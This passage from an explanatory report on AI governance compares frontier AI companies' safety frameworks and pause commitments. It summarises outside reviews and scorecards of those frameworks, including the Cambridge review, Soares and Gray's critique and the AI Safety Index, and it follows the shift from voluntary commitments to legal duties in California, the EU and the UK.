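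The policies also differ in how easily they would lead a company to stop development. Meta promises to stop if a model reaches "critical" risk and the company cannot reduce that risk. But its thresholds depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and on a plain reading a model might not qualify if a competitor's model offered the same help. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later.

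Companies have also changed which risks they track. OpenAI's 2023 list included persuasion, but the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework.

By 2026, publishing a framework was no longer purely voluntary, because a California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* that addresses this law and the EU's AI Act, in addition to its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and its *Voluntary Commitments* describes the RSP as the company's voluntary safety policy. The California law requires a company to describe how it sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but largely lets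 the company choose them.

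## How outside reviewers judged the answers

The companies' answers and Emerging Processes came out on the same day. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the two within four days and published scores for six companies through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Anthropic came first with 82%.

### The Cambridge review

Fifteen people, including specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and the security of language models, scored the answers. For each of the 42 practices in Emerging Processes, they gave a company 2 points if its answer met the practice, 1 if it "maybe" met it, and 0 if it failed, for a maximum of 84. At least two people worked independently on every score. The review does not include Inflection, which answered late.

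The reviewers gave an A for 90% or more, one grade lower for every ten percentage points below that, and an F for anything below 50%. The points in this table are the whole numbers that match the published percentages.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
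| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security controls; misuse |

Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling because it was the only company that had published a policy on it, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its three closest competitors all lost most of their points there. Anthropic led them by six or seven points, equivalent to fully meeting three or four more practices, so the RSP may account for the whole lead.

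Anthropic did worst on data input controls and audit. The reviewers believed it had thought the question was only about its users' data. As a result, it did not describe how it collects training data responsibly, audits its datasets or reduces the risks it finds in them. The reviewers also had a minor complaint that Anthropic had spread its answers over several web pages, which made them harder to analyse.

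The reviewers praised the physical security of Amazon's data centres, but Amazon had not mentioned model cards or committed to outside audits. They called Microsoft's security controls excellent, although they wanted the company to require several people to authorise access to model weights. Meta scored well on research but lost points on security and misuse, partly because it releases models for anyone to download.

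No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data and sharing what its own audits found. No company showed that it was ready to respond to the worst cases of misuse, for example by withdrawing a model quickly. Google DeepMind had mentioned withdrawal as a possible safeguard for riskier models, but evidently received a "maybe" at most for this. None of the six did especially well on sharing information with governments. All six met the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely.

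### What a score of 82% means

The reviewers wrote that "no company is meeting more than 82% of best practices". A "maybe" also earns a point, so Anthropic's score of 82% doesn't show that it met 82% of the practices.

If Anthropic fully met *m* practices and "maybe" met *b*, then 2*m* + *b* = 69, and *m* + *b* is at most 42. Anthropic could have fully met as few as 27 practices (64%), with 15 "maybe" met and none failed, or as many as 34 (81%), with one "maybe" met and seven failed. The reviewers' sentence is still literally true, since the share of practices a company meets cannot exceed its score.

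Lower scores are even less informative. Amazon's 49 points could come from 24 practices met and one "maybe", or from seven met and 35 "maybes". The headline percentages don't show this breakdown, but readers can look it up in the full spreadsheet the reviewers published.

Small differences between the companies' scores mean little. OpenAI scored one point lower than Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so changing one of its ratings from "maybe" to "meets" would have produced a three-way tie.

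All 42 practices also count equally. A company that has not prepared to pause training can make up the lost points with research on watermarks, although failing to prepare for a pause is surely more serious. Because 42 practices cannot be divided evenly among nine areas, the areas that officials happened to split into more practices have more influence on the total.

A bigger limitation is that the reviewers graded what companies wrote. A company with good safeguards would score badly if its answer was short, and a well-written policy would score well even if the company did not follow it. In Anthropic's strongest area, for example, the reviewers could credit the RSP as it stood in October 2023, but they could not know that in 2026 Anthropic would withdraw its general commitment to pause.

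It is also debatable whether the list was a fair standard. The UK government published it 22 days after the date of Anthropic's letter, required none of it, and wrote in a press release the same day that "safety best practices have not yet been established for frontier AI development". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, however, called the list a set of "best practice policies" that companies "should be following". A low score therefore shows that an answer differed from the list, not necessarily that the company fell short of an accepted standard.

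Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, asked for criticism and more detailed analyses, and invited readers to enter their own scores in the spreadsheet. They published it because they thought a public comparison would push companies to disclose and commit to more, show them where to improve, and encourage a "race to the top". They also concluded that regulation was necessary to make companies follow good practice.

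The review correctly identified scaling policies as the main gap. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published one within seven months, but they were already working on them, so it is hard to give the review much credit for those policies.

### Soares and Gray

Nate Soares, posting as So8res, published his critique on 31 October, with comments from Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely. Soares judged whether the policies were any good, whereas the Cambridge reviewers had checked whether the answers matched the government's list. Soares gave every company an F, though he wrote that "some get a much higher F grade than others".

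The grades follow from his view of the danger. Soares thinks that any technical progress towards AI smarter than humans carries an unacceptable risk, and he wants an indefinite halt. He therefore judged most of the nine requests by whether they might help to bring one about:

- **Scaling:** He was glad to see companies name conditions for pausing, but thought they had the default backwards. He would have developers stay where they are unless specific signs show that they really need to go further.
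- **Evaluations and red teaming:** He considered evaluations harmless at worst. Their main value might be to make it obvious sooner that a shutdown is necessary.
- **Security:** He supported the request but wanted the government to state outright that developers cannot keep releasing model weights openly forever.
- **Identifiers:** He liked these mostly as practice for a bigger task, which is knowing who is building AI and whether they take basic precautions.
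- **Misuse and training data:** He found both requests reasonable but doubted that they would do much against the largest risks.

He thought reporting to governments was clearly good and had no objection to a channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

Soares considered company policies much less important than several steps only governments could take. He wanted them to limit the computing power and capabilities of AI systems, monitor advanced chips and stop the development of better ones. His proposed panel of actuaries would estimate the risk from each company separately from the benefits it promised. In theory, companies would then pay "insurance premiums" to the people they endanger.

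He also asked what happens if the tests work and a leading company stops after finding a dangerous ability, while smaller groups are not far behind. Neither the company's policy nor the government's list contained a plan for that. This is probably his most useful objection, because it doesn't depend on his more extreme views. When Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in 2026, it gave much the same problem as a reason.

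The rankings were surprisingly similar given how different the questions were. Soares put Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, mainly because the RSP seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously. Gray rated the two about equal because OpenAI had not yet published its policy. Both put Amazon fifth and Meta last, as the Cambridge reviewers had.

The reviews differ mainly in where they rank OpenAI. The Cambridge reviewers marked it down for an unfinished scaling policy, while Gray gave it credit for a plan to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. He thought the plan was "wildly unrealistic" but liked that others could check whether OpenAI succeeded.

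Gray also persuaded Soares to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft. Google DeepMind had explicitly considered that a model might help someone build a bioweapon, whereas Gray found no mention of biological or nuclear risks in Microsoft's answer. He was less impressed by what Google DeepMind wrote about monitoring AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. The company described using AlphaFold's logs to count the benefits to researchers, not to look for people designing harmful proteins.

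Soares admitted he had only skimmed the answers and filled some gaps with what he knew about the companies. That makes his ranking a weaker guide to the documents, though Gray thought any meaningful evaluation would have to look beyond them. Gray wrote that unless a company avoids a question or says something plainly foolish, "there isn't actually much to evaluate". For example, one company might offer at most $15,000 for finding a flaw and another $20,000, and it is unclear whether the difference matters.

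### Civil society and Parliament

Other critics objected to the whole approach. On 1 November, twelve organisations and individuals from civil society at the summit signed the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. They thought the focus on frontier models was too narrow, because existing AI systems were harming people through discrimination, security failures and decisions about work and benefits. They wanted laws that require independent testing at every stage, let people seek redress and let regulators impose penalties.

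The signatories also argued that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak had objected only to the marking, but the assigning also matters because a company that chooses its own evaluators and decides what they can see has a lot of control over the result. The signatories wanted regulators and researchers to set the terms of access. One signatory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, had contributed to Emerging Processes but evidently did not endorse a voluntary system.

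Some attendees also worried about the influence the summit gave to a few companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, warned government leaders and executives that a few private companies could tighten their hold on the economy and social institutions.

Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative, was more positive about working with companies but did not think they could test their own models adequately. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that companies lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that national security testing requires, and that they lose money by waiting. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, but Clifford expected much more pressure to release the next version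 early. Even an excellent written answer on evaluations would not solve either problem.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached a similar conclusion three months later in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). It wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms "would be naïve", and it called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models. It also warned that companies might capture their regulators and wanted more transparency at AISI.

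Unlike Soares, the peers considered fears of human extinction exaggerated. They also thought the government had concentrated too much on a narrow idea of AI safety. They thought a catastrophe killing more than 1,000 people in the UK was unlikely within three years, but they could not rule it out. People can therefore reject voluntary commitments without believing that AI is likely to end humanity.

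In May 2024 a committee of MPs reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee thought these developers had broken the summit agreement. "Broken" is a little too strong, since the agreement was not binding. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, wanted the next government to name the developers publicly, according to the committee's press release on Wired-Gov.

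### Later scorecards

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more thorough scorecard that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They used public documents, test results, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

Anthropic came first again, but with only a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta a D+. The other five companies got a D- or an F. The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft. No company did better than a D+ in existential safety, the domain about preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

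The index avoids some weaknesses of the Cambridge review. The experts consider what companies do as well as what they write, including how their models perform on safety tests, how they respond to serious incidents, and how they handle military uses of AI. The experts can also give more weight to the indicators they think matter most. But the institute gives the six domains equal weight in its average, although one contains ten indicators and three contain four.

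Much of what companies do is still hidden from reviewers. The Future of Life Institute assumes that companies' official reports are true because it cannot verify them. Companies also rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting model weights, so the institute cannot assess that investment, and outsiders still know little about this area, one of the nine from 2023.

The institute also has strong views on AI development. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) lists both Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh among those who signed the 2023 letter. Both scorecards therefore come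 from people with positions on how fast AI should develop, though their judgements may still be sound.

The index is especially critical of companies for retreating from the kind of commitment that had helped Anthropic in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, which reviewers thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic restore its pause commitments and replace descriptive thresholds with measurable ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

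Testing models directly is another way to avoid relying on companies' own accounts. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold up against common tricks for getting around them. The index comes much closer to measuring conduct, but it covers only a small part of what Donelan asked about. It cannot show how well a company protects its model weights or whether it would delay a dangerous model.

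### From voluntary answers to legal duties

The UK has been slow to replace voluntary commitments with law. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. In February 2024, his government accepted that all countries would eventually want some binding rules for the most capable models. Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build these models, and won the election that July.

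In November 2024 the new government told the House of Lords that its legislation would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). By July 2025 it had not acted. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from American companies.

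By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the voluntary Seoul commitments, but METR counted only twelve with a published safety policy.

American states and the EU went further. California's SB 53 made published safety frameworks compulsory, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks, which lawmakers initially defined as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They may need to publish only a summary.

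Under the Californian law, a company's written policy has legal force, which the 2023 answers never had, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.
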